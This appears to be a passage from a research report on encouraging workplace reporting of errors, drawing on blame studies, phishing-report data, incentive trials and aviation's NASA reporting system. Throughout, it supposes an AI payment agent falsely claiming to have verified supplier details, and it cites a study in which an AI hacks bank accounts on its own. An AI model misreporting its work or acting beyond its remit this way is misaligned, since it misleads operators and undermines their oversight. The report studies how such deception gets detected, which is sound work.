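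### Who gets the blame when an AI was involved?

The size of R depends partly on whether the firm blames the clerk or the agent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to a complex automated system can end up absorbing the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The clerk who approved the payment is in that position, while the people who chose and configured the agent may work in another department.

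In experiments, observers do sometimes shift responsibility onto the person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants judged a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants. One member was a person, the other was either a person or an AI system, and the description did not reveal who had caused the error. Participants held the human member more responsible when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even for a minor filing error. The data suggest that participants saw the AI as having less freedom to act, and so saw the person as the one who could have done otherwise.

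*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found the opposite in a different situation. Fifty participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money and a system that decided by itself to hack bank accounts. On a 100-point scale, they gave the AI an average of 78.4 for blame and the user 45. In a second experiment, a user who explicitly ordered the hacking received 86.7 and the AI 47.4. However, when the researchers swapped the roles of human and AI, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both had done the same thing.

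The two sets of results may differ because of what participants knew. Carro and Lagnado told participants who had decided what, while Nyilasy and colleagues did not specify the cause of the error. If that explains the difference, the clerk will fare better when the firm can see that the agent falsely claimed to have verified the details, so an operator has a personal reason to save the log before anyone resets the agent. Participants also treated the user as less of a cause when Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story.

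Other comparisons also conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made an error. In another study it reviews, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. All these judgements were about invented cases and were made by people with no stake in them. Unlike those people, an employer faces a practical constraint, because it can give the clerk a written warning but cannot discipline the agent.

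### Do people weigh the costs at all?

Some of this evidence fits the view that people weigh consequences. Participants in the first experiment by Reif and colleagues foresaw the social penalty and were less willing to disclose. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can persuade people to follow a disclosure rule if the employer enforces it strictly, which means a higher q in the model. Even widespread concealment fits, since hiding is the better choice if discovery is unlikely enough.

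Self-interest explains the results on blame less well. In the last study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants who imagined sharing a failure with a partner gave themselves 55.6 points of responsibility when the partner was an AI and 45.3 when it was human. A self-interested person would have blamed the AI, which cannot object. Self-interest still played some part, because participants judging somebody else in the same position gave that person 64.1. Accepting responsibility in an anonymous survey has no consequences, so the clerk might answer differently with a job at stake. It is also unclear whether a stronger sense of responsibility would make the clerk more or less likely to report, since it could create a duty to warn others, which raises b, or add to the shame, which raises c.

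An employee also rarely has the information to weigh the risks. The clerk has minutes to decide and doesn't know how often auditors catch a bad payment or what the firm did to the last person who admitted one. People in that position probably rely on rough impressions, such as how a manager reacted to a colleague's mistake. If so, one harsh response that everyone hears about could outweigh a written promise of leniency.

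Timing also matters, because the clerk feels the embarrassment of reporting today, while any penalty for hiding comes months later, if at all. If the clerk gives a later penalty half the weight of an immediate loss, hiding a mistake they are sure they made counts as a loss of 0.5 instead of 1. Reporting with the penalty waived is also a loss of 0.5, so the waiver is no longer enough to make reporting the better choice, and the clerk is undecided.

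The weakest part of the model is b, because it can be adjusted to explain any single choice after the fact. If somebody reports against their own interest, we can say that conscience was worth more to them than the penalty. The model is more useful for predicting what happens when an organisation changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. A shorter form should bring in more reports, especially from people who are unsure. A waiver should bring in more reports from people who are sure they made a mistake, but few extra reports from people with only a faint suspicion, unless reporting is already easy.

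## Do employees use a phishing report button, even after they have clicked?

Some employees keep using a phishing report button for months, but few people report a phishing email after falling for it. This evidence is about email and applies to AI only by analogy. It bears on the cost model's predictions that an easy channel brings in more reports, including more false ones, and that people with a mistake to admit often keep quiet.

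### Fifteen months with a report button

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a company with more than 56,000 staff in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company picked them at random and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails between July 2019 and October 2020. Some emails asked people to check their password, and others had a fake delivery note attached. Before the study, the company had added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious emails. Another 6,300 employees had the button but weren't part of the experiment, so about 21,000 people could use it.

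Participants reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails, or 9.4%. Office workers who used computers all day reported 22% of theirs, and employees who rarely used a computer, such as team leaders in logistics, reported 10.2%. Shop staff who mostly used a single sales program reported the smallest share, 7.6%, and also fell for more of the emails than the other two groups. Over the 15 months, 71% of participants never reported anything.

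Reporting rates might be lower elsewhere, because two-thirds of the participants saw a warning on each simulated email that it looked suspicious. The researchers give no separate reporting rate for the third who saw no warning. The warnings clearly reduced what the researchers call dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs) in an attached document. Participants without warnings took 2,994 such actions, compared with 998 and 893 in the two groups with warnings, each of which was about the same size as the group without.

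The researchers found no sign that employees tired of reporting. The share of simulated emails that employees reported each day stayed roughly constant, and reports increased when the company introduced two new fake emails near the end. But 90% of those who reported anything sent six reports or fewer, which is unlikely to tire anyone. An operator who approves dozens of AI actions a day might have far more to report.

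Lain and colleagues also conclude that people report more when they hear that an earlier report was right. The company had randomly assigned half of the participants to receive a verdict on every report, and the other half to hear back only when the email was harmless. However, the researchers changed these groups before comparing them. They left out everyone who had never reported, and they moved people who had reported only harmless emails from the full-feedback group to the comparison group, because those people had never received a confirmation.

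People who were always wrong had mostly sent only one report, so moving them raised the average number of reports in the group they left and lowered it in the group they joined. Frequent reporters were also more likely to be right at least once, so they were more likely to count as having received a confirmation. Some of the difference between the groups would therefore have appeared even if feedback had no effect. A fairer test would keep everyone in the group the company first assigned them to. The same method could show whether rewards or deterrents work, a question that *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) examined in a later trial with 4,554 employees.

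### About half of the real emails reported are harmless

The researchers counted 68% of reports as correct, or 79% if reporting spam is also considered correct. The 68% appears to include the simulated phishing emails, which are always correct to report. Of the 7,191 other reported emails, 49% were harmless, 33% were spam or unwanted newsletters, and 18% were something worse.

A Dutch-led study of a bank with about 60,000 employees found a similar proportion. Doing, Barbaro and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank*, examined 50,000 emails that staff reported between January 2022 and April 2023:

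| What the email turned out to be | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 34.8% |
| Malicious | 26.1% |
| One of the bank's own tests | 23.4% |
| No direct threat, but best left alone | 13.3% |
| Impossible to classify, usually because the report was incomplete | 2.5% |

Of the reported emails that were not tests, 45% were harmless. Many of these looked suspicious, and about 80% put the reader under time pressure, compared with 72% of the malicious ones. In December 2022, reports of harmless emails jumped because the bank had sent a genuine message giving employees 60 minutes to change an expired password.

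About 500 people used the bank's reporting system each week, less than 1% of the staff. That number rose during the bank's large wave of simulated phishing in November 2022, and some people reported for the first time. Reports of harmless emails also seemed to rise during and after the wave, while reports of malicious ones did not. The bank had no comparison group, so other events could explain the changes.

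Sorting these reports took little human effort at the company that Lain and colleagues studied. An automated filter examined each reported email more thoroughly than the company's ordinary filter could, for example by following its links. IT staff decided only 689 of the 7,191 cases, about 1.5 a day, and overruled the filter in 50 of them. Reports from the last five months pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns, which together had sent the company 28,830 emails.

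Reports about AI could take more people to triage than phishing reports do. A filter can open a suspicious link and check where it leads, but somebody may have to read the log or phone the supplier to check an AI agent's claim that it verified the supplier's bank details.

False reports also inconvenience the reporter. At the bank, pressing the button moved the email to the deleted folder, so anyone who had reported a genuine request had to wait for the verdict, retrieve the message and do the work late. Doing and colleagues recommend answering reporters quickly and reassuring them that they should still report suspicious emails, even if this one was harmless.

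False reports were much rarer at a university that had no button. *I didn't click* (Pilavakis, Jenkins and colleagues, 2023) covers 984 phishing reports sent to the university's help desk over about nine months. The help desk judged only 22, or 2%, to be mistaken. People had to work out that the help desk was the right place and find its address, and the researchers suspect that this put off anyone who wasn't fairly sure. The university differs from the two companies in many other ways, but the contrast fits the model's prediction that people with weak suspicions report only when reporting is easy.

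### Who ticks the "I clicked" box?

The report button in the 15-month study came with a box that employees could tick to say they had opened the link or attachment, which made the report a self-report. The researchers measured how many participants reported an email straight after taking the dangerous action. They counted only the half of participants who received no training page, because that page told the others that the email had been a test.

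Only 6% of these people reported the email at once. Of those who did, 3.7% left the box for admitting they had clicked unticked. The researchers give no head counts, but if about half of the 3,747 participants who ever took the dangerous action were in this group, roughly 110 people reported at once and about four of them did not admit to clicking.

Nearly everyone who reported after clicking also admitted clicking, which suggests that the box discouraged few people from answering honestly. Most of the employees who didn't disclose a click never started a report. The result doesn't show that employees are generally open about their mistakes, because anyone who wanted to hide a click could avoid using the button.

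Some of the 94% who didn't report must have noticed nothing. Others may have realised what they had done and hidden it, quietly changed their password, or told a colleague instead. The company recorded only clicks, dangerous actions and reports, so it can't separate these groups. The 6% reporting rate could mean that 10% of the people who took the dangerous action realised their mistake and 60% of those reported it, in which case the company should mainly help people notice. It could also mean that 60% realised and only 10% of those reported it, in which case embarrassment or fear would be the bigger problem. People in the experiments on manipulative chatbots may also have had suspicions that they didn't flag.

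In 13% of the reports about simulated emails, the employee ticked the box to admit a mistake although the company had no record of a click. Lain and colleagues treat this as excessive caution, but some of these employees may have been right, because three of the eight emails had attachments and the company could not tell when somebody opened one without enabling its macros.

Industry figures on reporting after a click are somewhat higher. The telecoms company Verizon covers simulated phishing in its yearly report on data breaches. According to ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR Compromised*, the 2024 edition found that roughly 20% of users reported the simulated emails, and that 11% of those who clicked also reported them. IT Brew's *With phishing Verizon study shows a better self report card* (2024) attributes the figures to exercises that Verizon's partners ran in 2023, and quotes Verizon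 as saying that reporting had improved among both people who clicked and those who didn't.

The 11% is not directly comparable with the 6%. Verizon counted everyone who clicked, while Lain and colleagues counted people who went on to take the dangerous action and then reported immediately. Companies that run such exercises also often show people who fall for an email a page explaining that it was a test, and anyone who reports the email after seeing that page knows there is no attack to warn about.

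Verizon's averages also vary widely. According to DomainTools, a security company, the 2025 edition gives a reporting rate of 21% for people with recent training and a base rate of 5%. Recently trained people may differ from others in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap.

Clicks may be rare. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives a median click rate of 1.4% for simulated emails. If 11% of the people who clicked also reported, an exercise with 1,000 employees would produce 14 clicks and one or two self-reports. A company of that size would need many exercises to tell whether a new policy had made people more willing to report their own clicks.

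### Why people say nothing after clicking

For *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Distler (2023) watched 14 university employees at their desks through a webcam, after they had agreed to a study of how people use technology at work. After 55 minutes, each received a simulated phishing email that seemed to come from a professor they worked with, and Distler came back five minutes later to interview them. Seven of the ten people who hadn't clicked reported the email, but none of the four who had clicked reported it or told anyone.

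The four participants described feeling shocked, ashamed, embarrassed or angry with themselves. One had thought about using the report button but saw no point after clicking, and felt that "it would look a bit guilty". That person had previously worked for a company that punished people for clicking on simulated phishing and could dismiss them for doing it again. Another participant remembered falling for an earlier test and telling nobody, not even their husband, because "I was so ashamed and felt so stupid".

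Four people are too few to give a reporting rate, and they had only about five minutes. They also landed on a training page after clicking, so they had less reason to report than people who believed the attack was real. But their accounts show that someone can realise the mistake, think of the button and still decide not to use it. To find out how common this is, an organisation could send employees a short questionnaire soon after a simulated phishing email, as Distler suggests.

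Other people do admit to clicking. Pilavakis and colleagues closely read 270 of the help desk's phishing reports. In 28 of them the writer admitted clicking, and in seven the writer had given away information. Phrases like "I stupidly clicked" were common. In 35 reports, the writer specifically said they had not clicked. Since all the reports come from people who wrote in, they can't show how many others clicked and said nothing.

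Many of those who confessed wanted help. They asked whether they really had to change their password, or hoped to hear that no harm had been done. The help desk often failed to give this help, because its staff were too busy to read each report and answered in bulk with a standard text. People sometimes complained that their questions went unanswered. A clerk who has approved a suspicious payment might also be willing to report it if someone would then help them ring the bank.

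Embarrassment can also stop people from reporting when they have done nothing wrong. One person labelled their report of a real phishing email "tinfoilhat", apparently to acknowledge that they might seem paranoid. Pilavakis and colleagues also cite research by Kwak and colleagues, who found that many people didn't report because they doubted their judgement and feared being wrong. Others thought the email was too obviously phishing to be worth reporting.

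Some people don't know what to do with a suspicious email. One of Distler's participants had once reported one to an administrator, heard that it wasn't the administrator's job, and given up. Others worried about getting a colleague into trouble over a clumsy but genuine message, or expected reporting to create more work for them. Participants also disliked the words "report a phish" in the reporting address, because they seemed to require certainty. An address for "AI manipulation" could put people off in the same way, because an operator may know only that an agent's answer was odd.

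Employees who regularly report phishing mostly say they do it to protect others. For *Phishing Reporting in Organizations*, Burda, Allodi and colleagues interviewed 49 employees of a European university, most or all of whom had reported at least five emails. Protecting colleagues was mentioned by 34 of them, helping the university or its IT department by 29, and protecting themselves by 18. They said they were most likely to report convincing emails, because those could fool other people. These were committed reporters, and employees who stay silent may care just as much about their colleagues. But the finding suggests that AI manipulation may be harder to get reported, because an operator whom an agent misled in a private exchange may not think anyone else is in danger unless the organisation has explained that other staff use the same agent.

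### One report is enough when many people got the email

Phishing defences can work even when many employees don't report a suspicious email, because attackers often send the same email to many people, and those who spot it without clicking have no mistake to admit.

Reports can also come quickly. In the 15-month study, about 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if attackers targeted 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and one report would very probably arrive within five minutes.

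The five-minute claim is too strong at the lower end of that range. If a tenth of reports arrive within five minutes, 8 reports mean an average of 0.8 in that time, and 25 mean 2.5. If reports arrive independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e<sup>−m</sup>, where *m* is the average. That chance is 55% for 8 reports and 92% for 25.

Even the range may be optimistic. Participants reported the eight simulated emails at rates from about 6 to about 17 per 100 recipients. At the average rate of 9.4 per 100, the chance of a report within five minutes is 61%. Within half an hour, however, the chance rises to at least 94%, so the researchers are still right that a large group of employees can raise the alarm fast.

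The calculation assumes that people act independently, and they may not. An email that arrives at night could go unreported until morning, and colleagues who talk to each other may leave the report to somebody else. Pilavakis and colleagues found that some university departments had sent round their own warnings about an email, and suspect that others did so without telling the help desk. The company in the 15-month study never sent the same email to thousands of people at once, so it could not observe these effects. It also planned to simulate a fake request from the chief executive, which would have been closer to the clerk's case, but cancelled the simulation because the email caused confusion inside the company.

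An AI agent that misleads one person leaves no group of uninvolved recipients. The clerk was the only person who saw the agent's false assurance, and the clerk had already acted on it. If people in that position report as often as those who took the dangerous action in the phishing study, the firm has a 6% chance of hearing about it. The chance improves if the agent misleads several people separately:

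| People misled | Chance of at least one report if each has a 9.4% chance of reporting | Chance if each has a 6% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 6% |
| 5 | 39% | 27% |
| 20 | 86% | 71% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

These rates come from phishing, and nobody has measured the equivalent rates for AI manipulation at work. The table also assumes that people decide independently whether to report, but a manager who punishes the first person to speak up could silence the rest.

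The firm would also have to recognise that the reports are related. The university's help desk could group phishing emails because messages from the same campaign often had similar subject lines. But an AI agent can give each clerk a differently worded false assurance, about a different supplier and sum. If three clerks each reported a wrong account number to a different manager, the firm might record the reports as unrelated typing errors.

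## Do rewards, penalties or simulated attacks increase reporting?

In a field trial with 4,554 employees, the promise of a small gift did not increase phishing reports. Warnings about the consequences of another mistake led employees to fall for fewer fake emails, but the researchers didn't check whether the warnings affected reporting. This evidence is also about phishing rather than AI manipulation.

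### Chocolates for a correct report

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* describes the trial, which ran from August to October 2021 at a company in Switzerland with about 60,000 staff. Each participant received three simulated phishing emails, at least two weeks apart, linking to a page that asked for their login details. The company randomly divided participants into nine groups, one for each combination of training (a web page straight after a mistake, an email the next morning, or nothing) and motivation (a reward, a warning, or nothing).

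At the start, the 1,443 people in the reward groups received an email promising a "small gift" for correctly reporting phishing. The gift, which turned out to be a box of chocolates, was the only new thing, because the company had introduced a report button two years earlier.

Participants offered a reward but no training did not report significantly more emails than those given neither. Their reporting hadn't risen any faster since the weeks before the trial, and the other two reward groups did no better. The offer didn't make reports more accurate either.

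The prize was small and many people may not have known about it. When the researchers interviewed 25 participants afterwards, only a few remembered the scheme, partly because the company had offered the prize to only about a third of participants. Some remembered it because colleagues had posted their chocolates on social media. Almost all the interviewees said a reward wouldn't influence them, and several saw reporting as part of the job. "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing," one said. The trial lasted only six weeks, and the researchers published no margin of error for the comparison of reports, so they could have missed a modest effect.

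A scheme like this would give the clerk little reason to report. The scheme rewarded only correct reports, so it offered least to people with weak suspicions, and chocolates are too small a reward for admitting to a skipped phone call. A large payment might be enough, but it would go to people who approved a bad transfer and then reported it, while colleagues who had phoned the supplier got nothing.

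### Points and public credit

Companies can already buy software that turns reporting into a game. The *Phish Alert Button (PAB) Gamification Overview*, a product guide from the security-training company KnowBe4, describes a button that shows employees their new score, reporting streak and leaderboard position when they report a simulated phishing email.

Laboratory evidence for public credit is mixed. Jensen, Durcikova and Wright (2017), in *Combating Phishing Attacks*, had 104 students play an intern who manages a senior executive's inbox. Five of the 26 emails were phishing. Every student could see a shared board of reported emails. For some groups, the board also named the first person to report each email, showed the security team's verdict after 90 seconds, or did both.

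| What the board added | Students | Correct reports (out of 5) | False reports (out of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 3.48 | 2.12 |
| First reporter's name | 30 | 2.53 | 2.30 |
| Security team's verdict | 25 | 2.68 | 2.04 |
| Both | 24 | 3.54 | 2.96 |

Students who could see their name on the board said they felt more motivated to report, but with credit alone they made fewer correct reports. Jensen and colleagues recommend combining credit with verdicts, but the combination did no better than the plain board. It also had the most false reports, although that difference could be chance. It is hard to explain why credit and verdicts would each do harm alone but not together, so researchers should repeat the experiment with larger groups before employers rely on its results.

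Three later experiments, also in a simulated office, gave a more favourable result. Jensen, Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Phishing Reporting Using Security Gamification*, concluded that public credit worked best alongside rewards and punishments, but warned that displaying these publicly could lead to more false alarms. The punishments were for incorrect reports, so they would be a bad fit for AI manipulation, where an operator often has only a suspicion and the organisation needs to hear it.

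Public credit also suits people who spotted a trick better than people who fell for it. If a clerk topped a leaderboard for reporting their own bad approvals, the whole office would learn about those mistakes.

### A warning, with the manager in copy

In the Swiss trial, people in the warning groups received no messages about their mistakes until they entered details on a fake page. The next morning, they received an email, copied to their manager, warning that another mistake would lead to compulsory training. After a second mistake, they had a week to complete the training.

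The table shows how often people who had made at least one mistake went on to make more:

| What followed a mistake | People who made one | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Warning the next morning | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training page and warning | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Email the next morning with a link to training | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |

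The warning reduced repeat mistakes about as well as training did, but the threat may not have been the reason, because the warning also told people that they had made a mistake. People in the first row never learned that they had. People in the last row were told of their mistake the next morning in an email with no threat, and they did about as well. The comparison isn't perfect, because supervisors had to make sure that this group did the training, and the researchers didn't test the two groups against each other. Still, the result fits the researchers' view that these exercises help mainly by reminding people about phishing.

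The company recorded reports from all nine groups, but *Content, Nudges and Incentives* compares reporting only for the groups with rewards. The effect of the warnings on reporting therefore remains unknown and can't be inferred from the drop in mistakes. Someone who fears an email to their manager may click less often, but may also be less likely to report clicking on a real phishing email. Unlike in a test, the company may not already know that they clicked, so staying silent could protect them.

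Harsher penalties have produced a larger drop in mistakes. *Phishing feedback* (Bender, Horn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues at a manufacturing company. Employees who fell for a fake email got a visit from the security team, temporarily lost access to the intranet, had to explain themselves in writing and were told that their annual review might suffer. This lowered the share who fell for a second fake email by 25 percentage points, though they still fell for it about twice as often as employees who had avoided the first. But employees penalised this way might hesitate to admit a real mistake.

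### How staff react to tests and punishments

CREST, a British research centre on security threats, surveyed professionals who run security-awareness programmes and found that over 90% of organisations used sanctions. A separate CREST experiment compared a brief training message, a compulsory course and a loss of performance pay. All three made participants less likely to fall for phishing. The course and the loss of pay also increased anxiety and mental workload and made the treatment seem less fair, while the brief message had none of these drawbacks.

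Some people find simulated attacks upsetting even when nobody is punished. Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Stress*, surveyed 408 employees of a large manufacturer just after they had clicked on or reported a simulated phishing email. On a scale from 1 to 10, average self-rated stress was 5.4 among those who had clicked and 3.4 among those who had reported the email. One person who clicked wrote, "I now feel worthless within the company."

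Much of this gap may reflect relief at having passed rather than distress at having clicked. Employees who reported the email gave ratings well below their usual 4.8 for an ordinary working day, while those who clicked gave ratings close to their usual 5.5. Those who clicked were less confident that they could recognise phishing, but they may already have been so before the test. Only 5.4% of the employees who clicked or reported completed the survey. Most of those who gave written comments thought the tests were effective, including 82% of the commenters who had clicked.

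In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025) asked 793 people to imagine reviewing a company's plan to send its employees simulated phishing emails. Participants found the plan more acceptable if employees had agreed to take part, and less acceptable if a click could lead to an interview or dismissal. The subject of the email can cause trouble too. Schwab and colleagues recount how Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper company, caused public outrage by sending staff fake emails promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 after years of layoffs and wage cuts.

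Security agencies go further and say that fear stops people from reporting. NCSC, the British government's cyber security centre, warns that employees who are afraid for their jobs will not report mistakes. NCSC New Zealand's *Critical Controls* advises organisations to reward good behaviour because punishment can lead people to hide problems. This is plausible and matches what one of Distler's interviewees said about a former employer that punished people for clicking, but it is advice rather than a measured result. The evidence that punishment makes people anxious and feels unfair to them is stronger than the evidence that it reduces reporting.

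### Reminders that don't need a trick

The best argument for surprise tests is that they keep phishing in people's minds. Many interviewees in the Swiss trial said they needed regular reminders. Most of those who had fallen for several emails knew the warning signs but had been rushing through a full inbox.

Training people after they fail a simulated phishing test does little to prevent further failures. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) covers ten simulated phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of an American hospital system over eight months. Training after a mistake lowered the average failure rate by only about 2 percentage points, and more than half of all training sessions ended within 10 seconds. Failure rates varied much more between emails, from 1% or 2% for some to 30% for others, so an organisation could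 appear to improve by sending emails that are easier to spot.

Reminders can increase reporting even among people who haven't made a mistake. Bender and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 11,000 employees of an American health company. In each round, between 75% and 87% of recipients neither fell for the email nor reported it. A week after the first email, a random selection of these people received a message that congratulated them on not falling for the test and stressed the importance of reporting. They reported the next simulated email, sent a week later, more often than those who had received no reminder. However, they had no mistake to confess, and Bender and colleagues report this increase only for them, not for employees who had fallen for the first email.

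Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), a blog post by its security staff, argues that phishing tests should not deceive employees at all. It compares them to early fire drills, which sometimes took people by surprise and were more likely to injure them than to improve their chances in a fire. Buildings became safer once they had wider doors and lit exits, and announced drills replaced the surprise ones. American government rules require Google to run phishing tests every year. Google complains that the tests upset employees, burden the security team with thousands of needless reports, and require the company to bypass its own defences.

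In Google's proposed drill, the message begins "Hello! I am a Phishing Email", explains that this is a drill, and asks the reader to report it in the usual way. The organisation then measures how many people complete the exercise, how long the first report takes to arrive and to reach the security team, and how many reports have come in after 1, 4, 8 and 24 hours. NCSC's *Identifying and reporting a suspected phishing email* is also an open exercise, in which staff discuss questions about phishing.

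Google gives no evidence that people who complete a drill later report more real phishing. Practice should help those who don't know where to send a report, and the drill also reminds people to report. But because the email is labelled as a drill, it can't measure whether people would notice a disguised phishing email, or admit that they had fallen for it.

### What a drill for AI manipulation could practise

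It is unclear whether any organisation has run a simulated attack drill for AI manipulation. Experiments in which chatbots misled volunteers about hotels or books are similar, but those volunteers had no employer to report to and no mistake on their record.

The clerk's firm could adapt Google's format by running the exercise in a training copy of the payment system, under a banner that reads "Drill". The agent asks the clerk to approve new bank details for an invented supplier and claims to have verified them. The clerk opens the activity log, finds no sign of a check, and sends a report through the real reporting channel.

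A second round of the exercise could begin after the mistake. The screen would show that the clerk has already approved the change, and the clerk would have to report it. Writing "I approved this without phoning the supplier" about an invented mistake, with no risk of blame, might make it easier to report a real one, but this would need to be tested in a trial.

The firm could measure how long people take to report and count how many reports name the agent and the time of its false claim, instead of only a wrong account number.

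The people who receive the reports need practice too. The organisers could have clerks in three departments each report a different false claim made by the same agent, then see whether anybody connects the reports and how long it takes to suspend the agent. If nobody connects them, the firm has found a flaw in how it handles reports, without having to test any clerk.

An announced drill can't show how many operators would notice a false assurance during ordinary work. To measure that, the firm would have to plant false assurances without warning. It could then calculate a reporting rate and separate the operators who reported before approving a change from those who reported afterwards.

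The second group would probably be small. Suppose 6% of clerks who approve a planted change report it afterwards, the same rate as among employees who fell for emails in the 15-month phishing study, and the firm hopes a penalty waiver will double that to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 360 clerks under each policy who had approved a planted change. If half of all clerks approve one, it would have to test about 720 under each policy, and few firms have that many people approving payments.

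### When the employer's own agent lies

A simulated phishing email imitates a stranger, but in a surprise AI test the employer makes its own agent deceive its staff, which is itself AI manipulation. Some clerks would respond by checking more of the agent's claims. That would be sensible, given how often agents misstate their own work, but a clerk who stopped believing the agent altogether might also ignore its accurate warnings. Other clerks would blame the employer, and might wonder whether its promise not to punish people who report was also part of the test.

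Staff might also start to mistake real incidents for tests. One interviewee in the Swiss trial was confident they had never received real phishing at work, despite having fallen for two of the three fake emails. Another had opened two emails while sure they were bad. If a firm planted nine of every ten false assurances its staff received, a clerk who noticed one could reasonably assume a 90% chance that nothing was at stake. Reporting would take the same effort but seem much less worthwhile.

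The firm would also have to decide when to reveal the test. If the clerk finds out immediately after approving the change, they have no chance to report the mistake, so the firm can't measure self-reporting. To measure it, the firm would have to let the clerk believe for hours that they had sent $40,000 to a thief. Distler's participants felt shock and shame within five minutes of clicking on a fake email, even though no money was missing. A clerk who later discovered that the employer had staged the loss would have good reason to trust it less.

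Simulated attacks also carry technical risks. A change planted for a test must never reach the bank. Google warns that exceptions made to let test emails through could stay in place by accident and help real attackers. An instruction to lie could also stay in an agent's memory after the test. Using separate software to display a scripted message would be safer than telling the working agent to deceive people.

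As a compromise, a firm could ask staff to agree to a few planted cases during a particular month, reveal each one immediately and keep names from managers. The findings of Schwab and colleagues suggest that staff would accept this more readily than a secret test. People who expect planted cases will probably catch more than usual, so the firm should treat the result as an upper limit on how many people would normally notice. It would still have to learn from real mistakes whether people admit them.

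## How did aviation get people to report their own errors?

Aviation authorities got people to report their own errors mainly by limiting the penalties for those who did and, in the United States, by sending the reports to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. American pilots and other staff now send NASA more than 10,000 reports in a typical month. After Denmark's Parliament changed the law, air traffic controllers there reported about three times as many of the errors that had previously led to fines. This evidence applies to AI only by analogy. Both countries also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped.

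### Why American pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

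The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in spring 1975 and offered to waive penalties for people who used it. People did not trust the programme. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard attributes this to misgivings about a regulator both collecting sensitive reports and enforcing the rules. Reynard later directed the NASA system that replaced the programme.

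Pilots had some reason to be wary of reporting their errors to the FAA. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, recounts that contributors to an earlier FAA study of near collisions believed the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

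The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to discipline pilots, to run the programme instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and was soon receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, although its designers had expected 2,000. The FAA had already offered a waiver when it ran the programme itself, which suggests that who receives the reports matters. But the two programmes also differed in another way, because most aviation organisations had opposed the FAA's but agreed to recommend NASA's to their members.

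### How NASA removes the reporter's name

A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can report it to NASA on a paper or online form, with their name and contact details in a section called the identification strip. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA sends it with the name attached to the FAA, and also to the Justice Department for a crime or the National Transportation Safety Board for an accident.

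Two analysts read every report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may phone the pilot with questions. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, they can send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. NASA then date-stamps the identification strip, returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy, and removes any other details that could identify the people involved. It enters selected reports in a public database and destroys the originals.

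The report therefore starts confidential and becomes practically anonymous. NASA can question the pilot at first, but later has no name to give the FAA, a court or a journalist. The short period for questions is useful. Eisenbraun cites 1979 figures showing that analysts needed to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those.

This procedure suits lessons that will still be useful next month, but it would be too slow to recover the clerk's $40,000. A report about the agent's false assurance could go through such a system, while somebody would have to handle the payment separately.

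### What the penalty waiver covers

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current official guidance, sets out two protections for pilots who report to NASA. The first is that the FAA will not ask NASA for the reports or use anything in them to punish people, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

The second is the waiver, which matters when the FAA learns about an error in some other way, for example from another pilot's complaint. The FAA may still make a formal finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

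- The violation was inadvertent, not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned identification strip is the pilot's proof. The last condition allows for late discovery. AOPA explains that under the older wording, a pilot might first hear of a problem when an inspector called several weeks after the flight, when the deadline had already passed. Someone who discovers long afterwards that an AI agent misled them would need a similar allowance.

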